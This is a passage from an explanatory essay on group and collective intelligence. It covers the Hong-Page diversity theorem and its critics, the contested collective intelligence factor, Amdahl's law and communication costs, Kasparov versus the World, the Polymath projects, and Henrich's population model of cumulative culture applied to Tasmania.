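If shared mistakes do so much harm, it might be better to choose people who think differently than people who are individually good. Lu Hong and Scott Page claimed to prove a version of this for problem-solving teams in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). They modelled solvers who each have their own way of representing a problem and searching for better solutions. When one gets stuck, another continues from the same point, and the team stops when nobody can improve the solution.

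Suppose a problem has four possible solutions, worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 points. Anna can improve solution 1 to solution 3, and solution 2 to solution 4, but she gets stuck at 3. Ben can improve 1 to 2 and 3 to 4, but he gets stuck at 2. Starting from a random solution, Anna averages 3.5 points and Ben averages 3. Two people who think exactly like Anna still average 3.5, because they get stuck in the same place. Anna and Ben together always reach 4, because each can improve the solution where the other gets stuck.

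The theorem generalises this example. It assumes that solvers never make a solution worse, that none of them always finds the best solution, that every solution except the best can be improved by some type of solver, and that one type is better on average than every other. If a randomly drawn pool of solvers is large enough, it contains so many of the best type that a team of the top performers consists entirely of copies of one solver. A random team of the same size, if it is also large enough, almost certainly includes every type and so finds the best solution. In the example, with equal numbers of Annas and Bens, even random pairs average 3.625 points, slightly better than two Annas.

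In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, the mathematician Abigail Thompson called Hong and Page's arguments "fundamentally flawed" and presented their paper as an example of the misuse of mathematics. She has a good case, because the proof's assumptions already guarantee that a team with every type of solver succeeds, and its enormous pool turns the "best" team into one solver repeated many times. So the theorem compares a team that has every skill with copies of a single solver, and its result is hardly surprising. In real hiring, the ten best applicants aren't identical, and ten people picked at random may lack a skill the job needs.

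Hong and Page also ran computer simulations with less extreme team sizes. Random groups of 10, 20 and even 40 solvers did better on average than groups of the best solvers, according to The University Record's *Diverse groups find better solutions to problems, U-M researcher says*. But *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* (Reijula and Kuorikoski, 2022) replicated and analysed the models and found them inadequate for studying the trade-off between diversity and ability. It concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but the models don't reliably show when.

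University of Michigan News' *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks* explains that "diversity" in the study meant differences in how solvers represent problems and try to solve them. These may or may not go along with differences in background, though many people have also read the result as being about race or sex.

### Whether groups have a general intelligence

Real teams talk, argue and persuade one another, and some seem to do this much better than others. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) tested whether this reflects a general ability. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this with a single statistical factor, *g*. Woolley and colleagues looked for an equivalent factor in groups, which they called *c*. In two studies,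 they put 699 people into groups of two to five.

In the first study, 40 groups of three worked for up to five hours on tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiation. One factor, *c*, accounted for 43 per cent of the variance in the groups' scores, and the next largest for 18 per cent. Each group then played draughts against a computer. A group's *c* score had a correlation of 0.52 with its result. The correlation for its members' average intelligence was 0.18, which could easily be chance in a sample this small.

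The second study used 152 groups and a wider range of tasks, and the main factor accounted for 44 per cent of the variance. The final task was to design buildings, and *c* again predicted success better than the members' intelligence did. But when 63 people did the design task alone, their intelligence predicted their scores, with a correlation of 0.33. Working together seemed to weaken the link between intelligence and performance.

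Across the two studies, *c* correlated only weakly with members' average intelligence (0.15). It was higher in groups whose members were better at judging emotions from photographs of eyes (a correlation of 0.26) and lower in groups where a few people did most of the talking (−0.41 with the variance in speaking turns). Groups with more women also scored higher, largely because women did better on the eyes test. Cohesion, motivation and satisfaction did not predict *c*.

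These results suggested that a manager could build a clever team without hiring clever people, but other researchers have had trouble confirming that. *The Structure of Group Task Performance* (Crede and Howardson, 2017) reanalysed six published samples and found that the general factor explained little of the variance on many tasks. It also suggested that low effort might have inflated the correlations, since a group that isn't trying does badly at everything. *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups* (Woolley, Kim and Malone, 2018) replied that the data did not support this explanation.

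Bates and Gupta (2016) argued in *Smart groups of smart people* that *c* largely reflects the members' own intelligence. They ran three studies with 312 people, and, according to a summary on the Riot IQ forum, individual IQ explained around 80 per cent of the differences in group performance.

In *g versus c*, Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021) pooled the evidence available by late 2019. Across 857 groups, *c* had a correlation of 0.26 with performance on later tasks. Average IQ had a correlation of only 0.06, but that figure came from just five samples, and three earlier meta-analyses of group performance had found an average correlation of 0.28 for IQ. About 80 per cent of the studies Rowe and colleagues pooled were too small to detect such correlations reliably. They also found that every attempt by Woolley and her co-authors to reproduce the factor had succeeded, while every independent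 attempt had partly or completely failed. This is a good reason for caution, though it doesn't mean anyone did anything wrong, since the teams used different tasks.

The largest analysis, *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021), came out the following month. It combined 22 studies covering 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and reported strong support for a general factor. How the group worked together was the best predictor of this factor, followed by the members' individual skill and then the group's composition. Woolley was a co-author, so the analysis does not settle the worry about independent replication, but it gives individual skill a larger role than the 2010 paper did.

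More recent work suggests that collective intelligence may have more than one factor. *High-performing teams* describes a review by Graf-Drasch and colleagues, who found one factor for well-structured tasks, such as logic puzzles, but several for tasks involving planning, creativity or conflict. In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) reanalysed data from 22 studies and now favour a hierarchical model with three factors: collective memory, attention and reasoning.

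*The Effects of Group Composition and Dynamics on Collective Performance* (Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues, 2023) reports a preregistered experiment that first tested 1,200 people individually, then formed 197 groups of three. The groups had to assign imaginary students to rooms while following rules about who could live near whom. Members' average skill at this task predicted a group's performance better than skill diversity, social perceptiveness and differences in thinking style combined. Groups that took turns more were faster, but the benefits of extra communication did not justify the time it took. The experiment used only one kind of task and measured skill on that same task, which gives skill an advantage over a general IQ score as a predictor. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that members' ability barely matters.

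### What pooling cannot do

Even if *c* exists, it shows only that some groups are better than others, not that a group can do what none of its members could. *Collective intelligence in teams* explains that researchers study that ability separately, as synergy.

AI Impacts describes a 1932 study by Shaw in which groups of four solved reasoning problems far more often than individuals did, but nobody solved the last two problems, either alone or in a group. The groups working on those two rejected many wrong suggestions, usually because someone other than the proposer spotted the mistake, but catching mistakes was not enough to solve them. In 1938, Thorndike found that groups were better than individuals at solving crosswords but not at making them.

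These are small, old studies, but the arithmetic of pooling supports the same conclusion. An average always lies between the lowest and highest guesses, but it can be more accurate than any of them, so pooling is very good for estimating a number. A majority vote can only select an answer that someone has already given. Neither method can combine two halves of a proof. Hong and Page's solvers can do something like that, because each improves on the previous solver's solution, but they are building a solution together, not pooling finished answers.

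Markets, which pool the judgements of thousands of traders, have the same limitation. A reader commenting on AI Impacts' survey pointed out that nobody knows how to spend a hundred million dollars to set up a market that would itself design a thorium reactor. Traders could bet on which of several designs would work best, but engineers would have to produce the designs first.

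## Dividing intellectual work among many people

Engineers can design a thorium reactor by dividing the work among themselves, which traders cannot do by betting. One engineer works out the fuel, another the pumps and another the shielding, and together they produce a design that none of them had in mind at the start.

### How specialists do what none of them could

In the 1790s the French engineer Gaspard de Prony had to produce an enormous set of mathematical tables. Charles Babbage's *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832) describes how de Prony organised the work. Five or six mathematicians chose the formulas, seven or eight skilled calculators turned these into starting numbers and instructions, and 60 to 80 people, most of whom could only add and subtract, did the arithmetic.

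Addition was enough because of a trick called the method of differences. For example, starting with 1 and adding 3, then 5, then 7 gives the next three square numbers, 4, 9 and 16. The amount to add goes up by 2 each time. Someone following this procedure never has to multiply, or even know what a square is.

De Prony's mathematicians could have done all the sums themselves if they had lived long enough. But many products require more skills than one person could learn in a lifetime. If an airliner needs 50 specialisms and each takes ten years to learn, one person would need 500 years of training. AI Impacts gives the example of a hospital, which can treat many more kinds of illness than any one of its staff.

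Specialists can divide work if they need to know only a little about each other's parts. The engineer who designs a wing has to know how heavy the engine is, how hard it pushes and where it attaches, but not how to cast a turbine blade. Work is harder to divide when a change in one part keeps forcing changes in all the others.

### Amdahl's law

Some steps also have to wait for others. In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that such steps limit how much faster a computer gets when it has more processors, and the same reasoning applies to people. If a fraction s of the work must happen in sequence, and N workers share the rest equally, they finish faster than one worker by a factor of

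S = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

Suppose a project would take one person 1,000 days and 5 per cent of the work must be done in sequence. A thousand workers would still need 50 days for that part, plus 0.95 days for the rest, so they would finish in 50.95 days, 19.6 times as fast as one person. A hundred workers would take 59.5 days, so adding the other 900 saves less than nine days. However many people work on it, the project takes at least 50 days, which limits the speedup to 20 times.

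This is the same formula that gives the worth of a crowd whose errors correlate, with s in place of the correlation r.

Amdahl's law assumes that the task stays the same size, but large groups often take on larger tasks. A thousand surveyors are much more useful for mapping a continent than for mapping one village. In 1988 another computer scientist, John Gustafson, started with the time a large group takes and calculated how long one person would need. If a thousand workers spend 5 per cent of a project's duration on sequential steps and share out the work during the other 95 per cent, one person would need about 950 times as long to do it all. This is consistent with Amdahl's law because the sequential steps make up only about 0.005 per cent of the project's total work.

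### The cost of talking

Neither formula includes the time people spend keeping each other informed. In a group of n people, each can talk to n − 1 others, and each link joins two people, so there are n(n − 1)/2 possible links. Ten people have 45 links, a hundred have 4,950 and a thousand have 499,500.

If everyone on a project spends ten minutes a week with each of the others, a 40-hour week has room for 240 such conversations. With 120 members, each person spends about half the week talking, and the group gets through as much work as about 60 people who never have to talk. Beyond 121 members, each new person takes up more time than they contribute, and at 241 conversations take up the whole week. Frederick Brooks, who had managed development of a large operating system at IBM, warned in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later, partly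 because the existing staff have to stop and train them.

Real organisations avoid most of these conversations. A thousand people in a strict hierarchy need only 999 links, because everyone except the person at the top is linked to one boss. But a message may pass through several people who each shorten it, and everything that concerns the whole organisation has to go through a few people.

Speech is also slow. *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* (Coupé, Oh and colleagues, 2019) compared recordings of people reading in 17 languages and found that speech conveys about 39 bits per second on average. The rate is similar across languages because those with quicker syllables tend to pack less information into each one. Listeners probably learn less than this, since the calculation predicted each syllable only from the one before it, whereas listeners use the whole conversation.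 An ordinary gigabit computer link carries about 25 million times as many bits per second as speech. A radiologist with twenty years' experience can tell a colleague a diagnosis in a few seconds, but teaching the colleague to make that diagnosis takes much longer.

### An aircraft and a game of Go

Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* uses two tasks to show how much this matters. Boeing can design a far better passenger aircraft than any one of its engineers could. But if a company the size of Microsoft had tried to win at Go in 2010, it would probably have picked its strongest player, done little better than that person alone, and lost to the world champion. Arbital offers no measurements for either claim. The first is hardly in doubt, and the second is plausible because the value of a Go move depends on the whole board. A colleague who has studied one corner can report that the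 stones there are safe, but somebody still has to judge whether to sacrifice them for something elsewhere.

AI Impacts describes a small 1952 experiment in which Taylor and Faust had people play games like "twenty questions" alone, in pairs or in fours. Groups did better than individuals, but fours did no better than pairs. A good question depends on all the answers so far, so there is little for a third or fourth person to do separately.

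But in March 2016, six years after Arbital's imaginary match, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. Google's employees could not have divided up the work of playing Go, but they could divide up the work of building a program to play it, since one person can write the search while another trains the network. In Bostrom's terms, victory was outside the company's direct reach in 2010 but within its indirect reach. The contrast between aircraft and Go is therefore good evidence about what people can do by talking to each other, but much weaker evidence about what an organisation can eventually achieve.

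### Kasparov against the World

Arbital also cites the 1999 chess game between Garry Kasparov and "the World", which Kasparov won. Nielsen's *Kasparov versus the World* treats the same game as convincing evidence that a large group can solve creative problems well beyond the ability of any one member.

The game began on 21 June on a Microsoft website, with each side taking about one day per move. After Kasparov moved, four coaches aged 14 to 19 each recommended a reply. Anyone could then vote, and the World played the move with the most votes. Microsoft (1999) counted more than three million visitors, but *The Kasparov-World Match* (Marko and Haworth, 1999) puts the number of voters at about 5,000. Between 90 and 95 per cent of them saw only the coaches' recommendations. The rest met on a bulletin board, where 10 to 20 people became regular and respected analysts.

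One coach, 15-year-old Irina Krush, worked closely with the message board. She kept a public tree of possible moves and replies, with the best arguments for and against each, so people didn't waste time on ideas others had already refuted. Stronger players began to send her their analysis. The World played her recommendation every time from move 10 to move 50.

*The Greatest Game in the History of Chess* (Krush and Regan, 1999) records where many of the ideas came from. Krush found the World's tenth move herself and studied it for over a week. Nobody had played it in a recorded game, and Kasparov later called it a great move. Alexander Khalifman, a Russian grandmaster who won a world championship while the game was going on, suggested move 18. Krush's three fellow coaches all preferred a different move, but Khalifman's won the vote by 43 per cent to 35. A poster who called himself "Yasha"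 was the first to suggest move 26, and one of Krush's trainers spent a night checking the most worrying replies. The other coaches again agreed on a different move, and Yasha's won by 42.61 per cent to 42.14.

By move 50 only seven pieces remained. Computers have since worked out every position with so few pieces, and this one was a draw with correct play. The voters rejected Krush's recommendation at move 51, for the first time in 40 moves, and again at move 52. Marko and Haworth thought the move 52 vote was probably the crucial mistake, but the later calculations show that the World could still have drawn after it. The losing move was the 54th, which Krush and others on the bulletin board had recommended. Another coach, Étienne Bacrot, had suggested a move that would have drawn.

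At move 58 an email failure delayed Krush's recommendation, and the World chose a move that players on the bulletin board knew would lose quickly, though her move would have lost too. Angry players then voted to give away their queen. Microsoft threw out that vote because some people had voted many times. One participant had already shown that he could supply 5 per cent of the votes by himself. The World resigned on 22 October, after 62 moves.

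Kasparov said he had never worked so hard on a game. In *Kasparov Versus the World*, Regan writes that he and others expected to need no more than a couple of weeks to find where the World had gone wrong. It took far longer, and Regan had to withdraw some of his conclusions when another analyst spotted a check he had missed.

### What the game shows

Nielsen argues that the World played better than any of its members could have, because Krush combined everyone's best ideas while stronger players knew only their own. A chess player called Steven, commenting on Nielsen's essay, was less surprised by how well the World played. He put Kasparov's rating 300 to 400 points above Krush's and about 150 above Khalifman's. By the usual rating formula, a player 150 points weaker should score about 30 per cent, counting a draw as half a win. Having a day per move also removes much of a champion's advantage,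 since everyone can look up openings and try out moves on a real board. Steven would have bet on three ordinary grandmasters to beat Kasparov under those conditions.

He also explained why thousands of weak voters did so little harm. A typical position has about 30 legal moves. If 90 per cent of voters chose at random, they would give each move about 3 per cent of the total vote, and the other 10 per cent could decide the result by agreeing on one move. Weak voters do harm when they all choose the same tempting mistake.

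These explanations are hard to separate with one game, because nobody knows how Krush and Khalifman would have done alone at a day per move. Kasparov also had help from advisers and a computer, and he read the World's bulletin board. The game shows that a few strong players with a good coordinator and plenty of time can hold their own against a much higher-rated champion for months. It gives little reason to think that another 5,000 voters would have helped. Yasha's move does support Nielsen's view, though, because a closed team of grandmasters would never have heard from him.

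Other crowds have had mixed results. In 1996 Anatoly Karpov, another former world champion, easily beat an internet crowd that had much less help with coordination. The World lost to Viswanathan Anand by move 24 (McShane, 2024). In 2025, some 143,000 people held Magnus Carlsen to a draw over six and a half weeks (Michigan Public, 2025). They had advisers, and The Week in Chess' *Magnus vs The World drawn in 33 moves* (2025) reports that Carlsen got a small advantage but couldn't exploit it. Chess programs are also far stronger than they were in 1999 (*Before Vishy Vs. The World, There Was Kasparov Vs. The World*). If even a few influential voters consulted one, the draw would be weak evidence of what people can do together.

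### The Polymath project

Mathematics suits distributed work better than chess in one respect, because contributors don't have to vote on what to do next. A good suggestion is useful even if it is unpopular, and reading a bad one wastes only a few minutes.

In January 2009 the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers asked on his blog whether "massively collaborative mathematics" was possible, and invited readers to help find a new proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem. The simplest interesting case concerns strings of the digits 1, 2 and 3. Replacing both x's in a template such as 1x3x with 1, then 2, then 3 gives 1131, 1232 and 1333, which together form a "line". If n is large enough, any collection containing one in a thousand of the strings of length n must include a complete line. The same holds for any smaller fraction and any number of digits.

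Hillel Furstenberg and Yitzhak Katznelson proved the density Hales-Jewett theorem, a result in combinatorics, in 1991 with advanced methods from another branch of mathematics. Timothy Gowers wanted an elementary proof, which nobody had found. Gowers and Nielsen's *Massively collaborative mathematics* (2009) reports that 27 people wrote about 800 substantial comments in 37 days. By then they were fairly confident that they had an elementary proof, which they published under the name D. H. J. Polymath.

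Twenty-seven people is not a massive collaboration, and a much smaller group did most of the work. That group included Gowers and Terence Tao, both winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. They might well have found the proof without the others, but probably not in 37 days.

A later Polymath project shows more clearly where collaboration helps. In 2013 Yitang Zhang, working alone, proved that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by less than 70 million. His argument had several stages, and anyone who improved one stage could pass a better number to the next. A Polymath group that included Tao worked on these stages and lowered the bound to 4,680 within months. Then James Maynard, also working alone, found a different method that lowered it to 600, and the group refined that to 246. The group was very good at improving an argument it could divide into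 parts, but the new ideas came from Zhang and Maynard. Several other Polymath projects failed.

### Large and small teams

Wu, Wang and Evans (2019) looked for a similar pattern across science and technology in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*. They analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. To measure whether a paper had opened a new direction or developed an existing one, they looked at what later papers cited:

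D = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

Here a is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, b is the number that cite both, and c is the number that cite only its references. The idea is that a disruptive paper makes people stop citing what came before it. D runs from −1 to 1. If six later papers cite only the paper, two cite both and two cite only the references, D is (6 − 2)/10 = 0.4.

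As teams grew from one member to 50, their papers fell by about 70 percentiles in disruptiveness, their patents by 30 and their software by 50. The pattern persisted when Wu and colleagues compared papers by the same author in teams of different sizes, so differences in who joins large teams don't fully explain it. The same person may still choose different problems in a large team. Someone can try a strange new idea with one colleague, but a project that needs 50 people usually needs a well-established question to get funding.

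Later work has cast doubt on the measure. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation*, argue that D falls as reference lists get longer, because a later paper is then more likely to cite at least one of the same references by chance. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset artefacts are the hidden drivers of the declining disruptiveness in science*, found that if a database has lost a paper's references, the paper gets the maximum score of 1 as soon as anybody cites it. Both criticisms mainly concern the claim that science has become less disruptive over time, but they could also affect the comparison of teams if large teams cite more or have more complete records. Most papers also score close to zero, so a large fall in percentile can be a small change in D.

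Even if the pattern is real, important work can score low. Wu and colleagues' examples of papers that develop earlier ideas include a 1995 report by seven physicists who had made a Bose–Einstein condensate, a state of matter that theorists had predicted 70 years before. The report scored −0.58 because later papers kept citing the theory alongside it. The team's leader, Wolfgang Ketterle, shared a Nobel Prize for the experiment.

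## Building up knowledge over generations

The physicists who made a Bose–Einstein condensate in 1995 relied on theory from the 1920s, and on lasers, vacuum pumps and magnets that others had spent decades improving. So people can divide work across generations as well as among colleagues, even if they never meet.

Anthropologists use the term cumulative culture for knowledge and techniques that people pass on and improve until no individual could reinvent them alone. Even a simple technology can depend on it. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, describes how foragers in Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, made bone-tipped arrows. The process had 14 steps and required seven tools, four kinds of wood and six other materials. Four of the tools had no other use. A small mistake in straightening the wood or attaching the feathers could spoil the arrow. Even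 a clever person would be unlikely to work out the whole process in a lifetime without a teacher.

### The ratchet and the collective brain

The psychologist Michael Tomasello compares cumulative culture to a ratchet, a toothed wheel that turns forwards but cannot slip back. Somebody improves a technique, other people copy it well enough to keep the improvement, and the next improver starts from there. People also combine techniques, as when somebody first tied a stone blade to a wooden handle. People often don't know why a technique works, but they can copy it and notice when a new version works better.

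In 2016 Michael Muthukrishna and Joseph Henrich called a society that learns in this way a "collective brain", because its new ideas come from a whole network of people who learn from each other and seldom from one genius. Schimmelpfennig, Razek and colleagues (2022), in *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain*, list three things that affect how fast such a society innovates. Each can also do harm:

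- Sociality is the number of people and how well connected they are. More connections give everyone more people to learn from, but in a small group they can also lead everybody to copy the same thing.
- Fidelity is how much knowledge survives copying. Language, teaching, writing and printing all increased it, and language models may be doing so now. But long schooling delays people's most productive years, and faithful copying can make everyone think alike.
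- Variety is the range of skills, beliefs and tools that people can combine. With too much of it, people have trouble understanding each other.

### Henrich's model

Henrich's 2004 paper turns the first two of these into a formula. Suppose N people learn to make fishing nets, and each tries to copy the best net-maker of the previous generation. Most fall short, typically by an amount *a*. But their results vary, with a spread measured by *b*, and occasionally someone does better than the person they copied, through luck or a useful mistake.

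Henrich assumed that the results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail on the high side. Its peak, m, is *a* below the skill of the person everyone copied, and its average is 0.577*b* above the peak. The probability that one learner's skill is no higher than x is

exp(−e^(−(x − m)/b))

The probability that all N learners' skills are no higher than x is this expression raised to the power N. The result is the same curve with its peak moved up by *b* ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. So the best of N learners is, on average, *b* ln N better than the average learner.

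When the next generation copies that person, its average skill gains *b* ln N from aiming at the best person instead of the average one. It loses *a* in copying and gets back 0.577*b*, because the average result is above the typical one. Altogether:

change in average skill per generation = −a + b(0.577 + ln N)

If N is too small, the change is negative and the skill declines. Setting the change to zero gives the critical population:

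N = e^(a/b − 0.577)

The critical population is about 616 learners for a skill with *a*/*b* = 7 and about 4,550 for a harder one with *a*/*b* = 9.

| Difficulty (*a*/*b*) | Critical population | Change per generation with 4,000 learners | Change per generation with 1,000 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 616 | +1.9*b* | +0.5*b* |
| 8 | 1,674 | +0.9*b* | −0.5*b* |
| 9 | 4,550 | −0.1*b* | −1.5*b* |

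If a population falls from 4,000 learners to 1,000, people therefore keep getting better at the easiest of these skills, only more slowly, but start to lose the middle one. They lose it even if they stay just as intelligent and still copy the best person available, because that person is slightly worse at it in each generation.

The spread of results helps because it occasionally produces a learner who outperforms the teacher. If everybody copied perfectly, *a* and *b* would both be zero and nobody would improve.

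Because of the logarithm, each extra person helps less than the last. Going from 1,000 learners to 8 billion raises the positive part of the formula from 7.5*b* to 23.4*b*, so eight million times as many people only roughly triple it. The formula also implies that a large enough population will improve forever at a steady rate, because *a* is constant. In practice, *a* probably grows as a skill becomes more advanced and harder to learn. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues describe a model by Alex Mesoudi in which this growing difficulty makes progress level off. They give his example of mathematics students, who typically learn nothing discovered after 1900 unless they do a doctorate.

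### The Tasmanian puzzle

Henrich built the model to explain what happened in Tasmania. People walked there from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans began to arrive in the eighteenth century, the Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometres to the north had almost all of these and hundreds more, including nets, boomerangs, spear-throwers and sewn bark canoes.

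The Tasmanians' own ancestors seem to have had more as well. At the Rocky Cape site, there were three stone tools for every bone tool 7,000 years ago and 15 for every one 4,000 years ago. Bone tools and fish bones both disappear from the record about 3,500 years ago, although fish had probably supplied a fifth of the Tasmanians' meat. Stone tools, however, gradually improved.

The model can produce this mixture of losses and gains. Henrich started with an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians at European contact and left out children, older people and one sex, since men and women did different work. That leaves about 800 people learning any particular skill. By his formula, they would slowly lose any skill with *a*/*b* above about 7.3. Before the sea rose, Tasmanians could also learn from people on the mainland, so they could have kept up harder skills.

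However, nobody had measured *a* or *b* for any of these skills. Henrich hoped that archaeologists would estimate them by experiment. Without such measurements, it is easy to conclude after the fact that the lost skills must have been the hard ones.

### Whether Tasmania fits the model

Archaeologists disagree about whether there was a decline to explain. Some of the fish bones may have come from the stomachs of seals, in which case the Tasmanians may never have fished. Henrich replied that never learning to fish on an island surrounded by fish would be just as puzzling. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (Fay, De Kleine and colleagues, 2019) cites a more damaging review, according to which the Tasmanians lost simple bone tools but then made more complex things, including stone tools, clothes and canoes. If that is right, it is roughly the opposite of what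 the model predicts.

Other researchers suggest that the Tasmanians gave up some tools because they no longer needed them. For example, grease and ochre may have kept people warmer than clothes, and seals may have been a better source of food than fish. Henrich responded by comparing the Tasmanians with the people of Tierra del Fuego, who lived in a similar but colder place and also hunted seals and birds. They had sewn capes, bows, nets, barbed harpoons and canoes with proper paddles, and they ate a lot of fish. This is a good argument against climate as the explanation. There were also at least twice as many Fuegians as Tasmanians, and they had regular contact with larger groups to the north, which fits Henrich's model. But comparing two places can't show which of their many differences mattered.

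Dwight Read raised another problem by pointing to small populations that maintain highly complex technologies, as Houkes (2012) reports in *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory*.

In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Vaesen, Collard and colleagues challenge the model's assumption that everyone copies the most skilled person. They cite studies of small societies in which children learn mainly from their parents. In their simulations, population size had no effect on skill when people copied only their same-sex parent or only the most common behaviour.

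In *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues reply that people usually learn first from their parents and then from anyone they see doing better. Aka foragers in central Africa, for example, learn from great hunters. Henrich's 2004 paper had also covered the case where only some learners copy the best person. In his formula, skill then changes more slowly, but the critical population stays the same.

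This version of the formula assumes that people lose nothing, on average, when they copy their parents. Suppose instead that they lose as much as when they copy an expert, and that only one learner in five copies the best person. The best of those learners will keep improving on the previous best as long as their group is larger than the critical population. For a skill with *a*/*b* = 7, a total of 3,080 people would then be enough, compared with 616 before. Henrich's conclusion therefore holds even if most people learn from their parents, but it fails if nobody copies experts.

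*Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* discusses a suggestion by Alex Bentley and Michael O'Brien that the result may depend on using a Gumbel distribution instead of an ordinary bell curve. When the number of learners grows from 1,000 to 4,000, the best learner moves from 5.4 to 6.5 standard deviations above average on a Gumbel curve, but only from about 3.2 to 3.6 on a bell curve. Population size still matters with a bell curve, but only about a third as much.

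Vaesen and colleagues also object that people can make up for having fewer good teachers by practising more. They question Henrich's definition of a complex skill as one that is hard to copy, since other researchers count a tool's parts or look at how much the parts depend on each other. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, used the last of these measures to simulate skills in populations of 10 and 500. The larger population reliably built up more skill when the parts were fairly independent, but not when they depended heavily on each other, because one copying mistake could then upset many parts at once.

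The model shows that a society can lose a skill even though everyone tries to learn it from the best teacher. It is much less certain that this happened in Tasmania. Henrich and colleagues say that little in the theory depends on this one case, and in their reply they leave the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper.

### Counting tools

If population size matters, larger societies should usually have more tools. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) tested this on 40 farming and herding societies in Africa, Asia, the Americas and Oceania. The researchers counted the tools each society used to get food, and the separate parts in those tools. Population size accounted for 27 per cent of the variation in the number of tools and 39 per cent in the number of parts, with all three numbers on logarithmic scales.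 Rainfall and temperature, which the researchers used to estimate the risk of running out of food, made no significant difference.

These figures don't prove that larger populations cause richer toolkits. Better tools produce more food, which can support more people, so richer toolkits may instead cause larger populations.

An earlier study by Collard and others found that the risk of running out of food predicted the toolkits of 20 hunter-gatherer societies, and that population size had no effect. Collard and colleagues suggest that population size may matter more to farmers, that hunter-gatherers may be better at sharing information, or that the effect may appear only in populations above about 12,000. A later review by Collard and others, quoted in *Expanding the causal menu*, reports that more than two-thirds of the tests so far do not support the hypothesis.

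Henrich and colleagues object that many of these tests use the wrong number. The theory depends on how many people share information, and a census of one group leaves out the neighbours it learns from. *Modelling effects of inter-group contact* (Ben-Oren, Strassberg and colleagues, 2023) shows how large a difference this could make. In its simulation, people invent tools at a rate proportional to N, the group's size. Each tool's chance of being lost is proportional to 1/N, since a tool that many people know is unlikely to disappear. The number of tools settles where inventions balance losses, which makes it proportional to N². An isolated group of 200 people has 40 tools, and one of 400 has 160.

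If one person very occasionally moves between these two groups, the smaller group ends up with about 135 tools. The larger group lacks about 55 of these, partly because it has forgotten some of the tools it passed on. There are still 200 people, but they have as many tools as an isolated group of about 370.

This could explain why so many tests have failed. It also makes the theory harder to test, because moves this rare would leave little trace. A researcher can always suppose that a small group with many tools had unrecorded visitors. Collard and colleagues doubt that contact explains the difference between farmers and hunter-gatherers, since they used the same sort of population estimates for both.

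### Fishing nets and paper planes

Experimenters can control who learns from whom. In *Experimental evidence for the influence of group size on cultural complexity* (2013), Maxime Derex and colleagues had people make arrowheads and fishing nets in a computer game. Players in larger groups made better ones. In another experiment, people who learned from five demonstrators maintained image-editing and knot-tying skills better than people who learned from only one.

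Fay and colleagues noticed that people in both experiments could pick out the most successful example and ignore the others. They removed this option in an experiment with 543 students, who made paper planes and tried to fly them as far as possible. Each series had eight generations. In some series, each student saw one plane from the previous generation, while in others each had to look at two or four. Everyone had the same average time to study each plane. Other students worked alone and made eight planes in a row.

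| What students learned from | Change in flight distance from the first generation or attempt to the eighth |
|---|---|
| Only their own earlier planes | +1.38 m |
| One other person's plane | +1.21 m |
| Two other people's planes | +0.22 m |
| Four other people's planes | −0.23 m |

The changes in the last two rows could easily be due to chance. The larger groups started with an advantage, because the best of four planes usually flies further than a single plane. But students who saw more planes copied them less closely, perhaps because they couldn't remember so many at once. The students working alone had much more practice than the rest, so their result isn't directly comparable.

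These groups were all far smaller than a society. Fay and colleagues varied how many examples each learner had to study. In Henrich's model, learners recognise the best person immediately and without effort, however large the population. In the experiment, they had to spend time and memory on the bad planes too. The two results are compatible if a large population helps only when people have an easy way to find its best ideas. Reputation, apprenticeship, textbooks and prices all help people find them.

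### Combining old ideas

A population may also gain from its size because people can combine the tools they already have. Ten tools make 45 possible pairs, and 20 make 190, so doubling the number of tools gives about four times as many pairs.

*Greater than the sum of its parts?* (Creanza, Kolodny and Feldman, 2017) includes combinations of tools in a model with the same balance of invention and loss as Ben-Oren and colleagues' simulation. The number of basic tools is proportional to N², where N is the population size, so the number of combinations is proportional to N⁴. Doubling the population gives four times as many basic tools and 16 times as many combinations. In one run, 50 people had about 40,000 tools as a single group, but only about 8,000 when split into two isolated groups.

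These numbers aren't meant to be taken literally. Creanza and colleagues assumed that every pair of basic tools makes something useful and that people discover every useful combination at once, and they warn against fitting the numbers to real data. If only one pair in a hundred were useful, there would be far fewer combinations, but the number would still be proportional to N⁴. It would grow more slowly if people didn't have time to try every pair or if useful pairs became rarer as tools accumulated, both of which seem likely.

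Henrich's logarithm gives the speed at which people improve one skill, while Creanza and colleagues' formula gives the number of tools at which a population stops adding more. Although they measure different things, the two formulas leave very different impressions of what a larger population can do. Neither has enough evidence behind it to support a forecast. Economists have studied the same question with much better data from the past two centuries.

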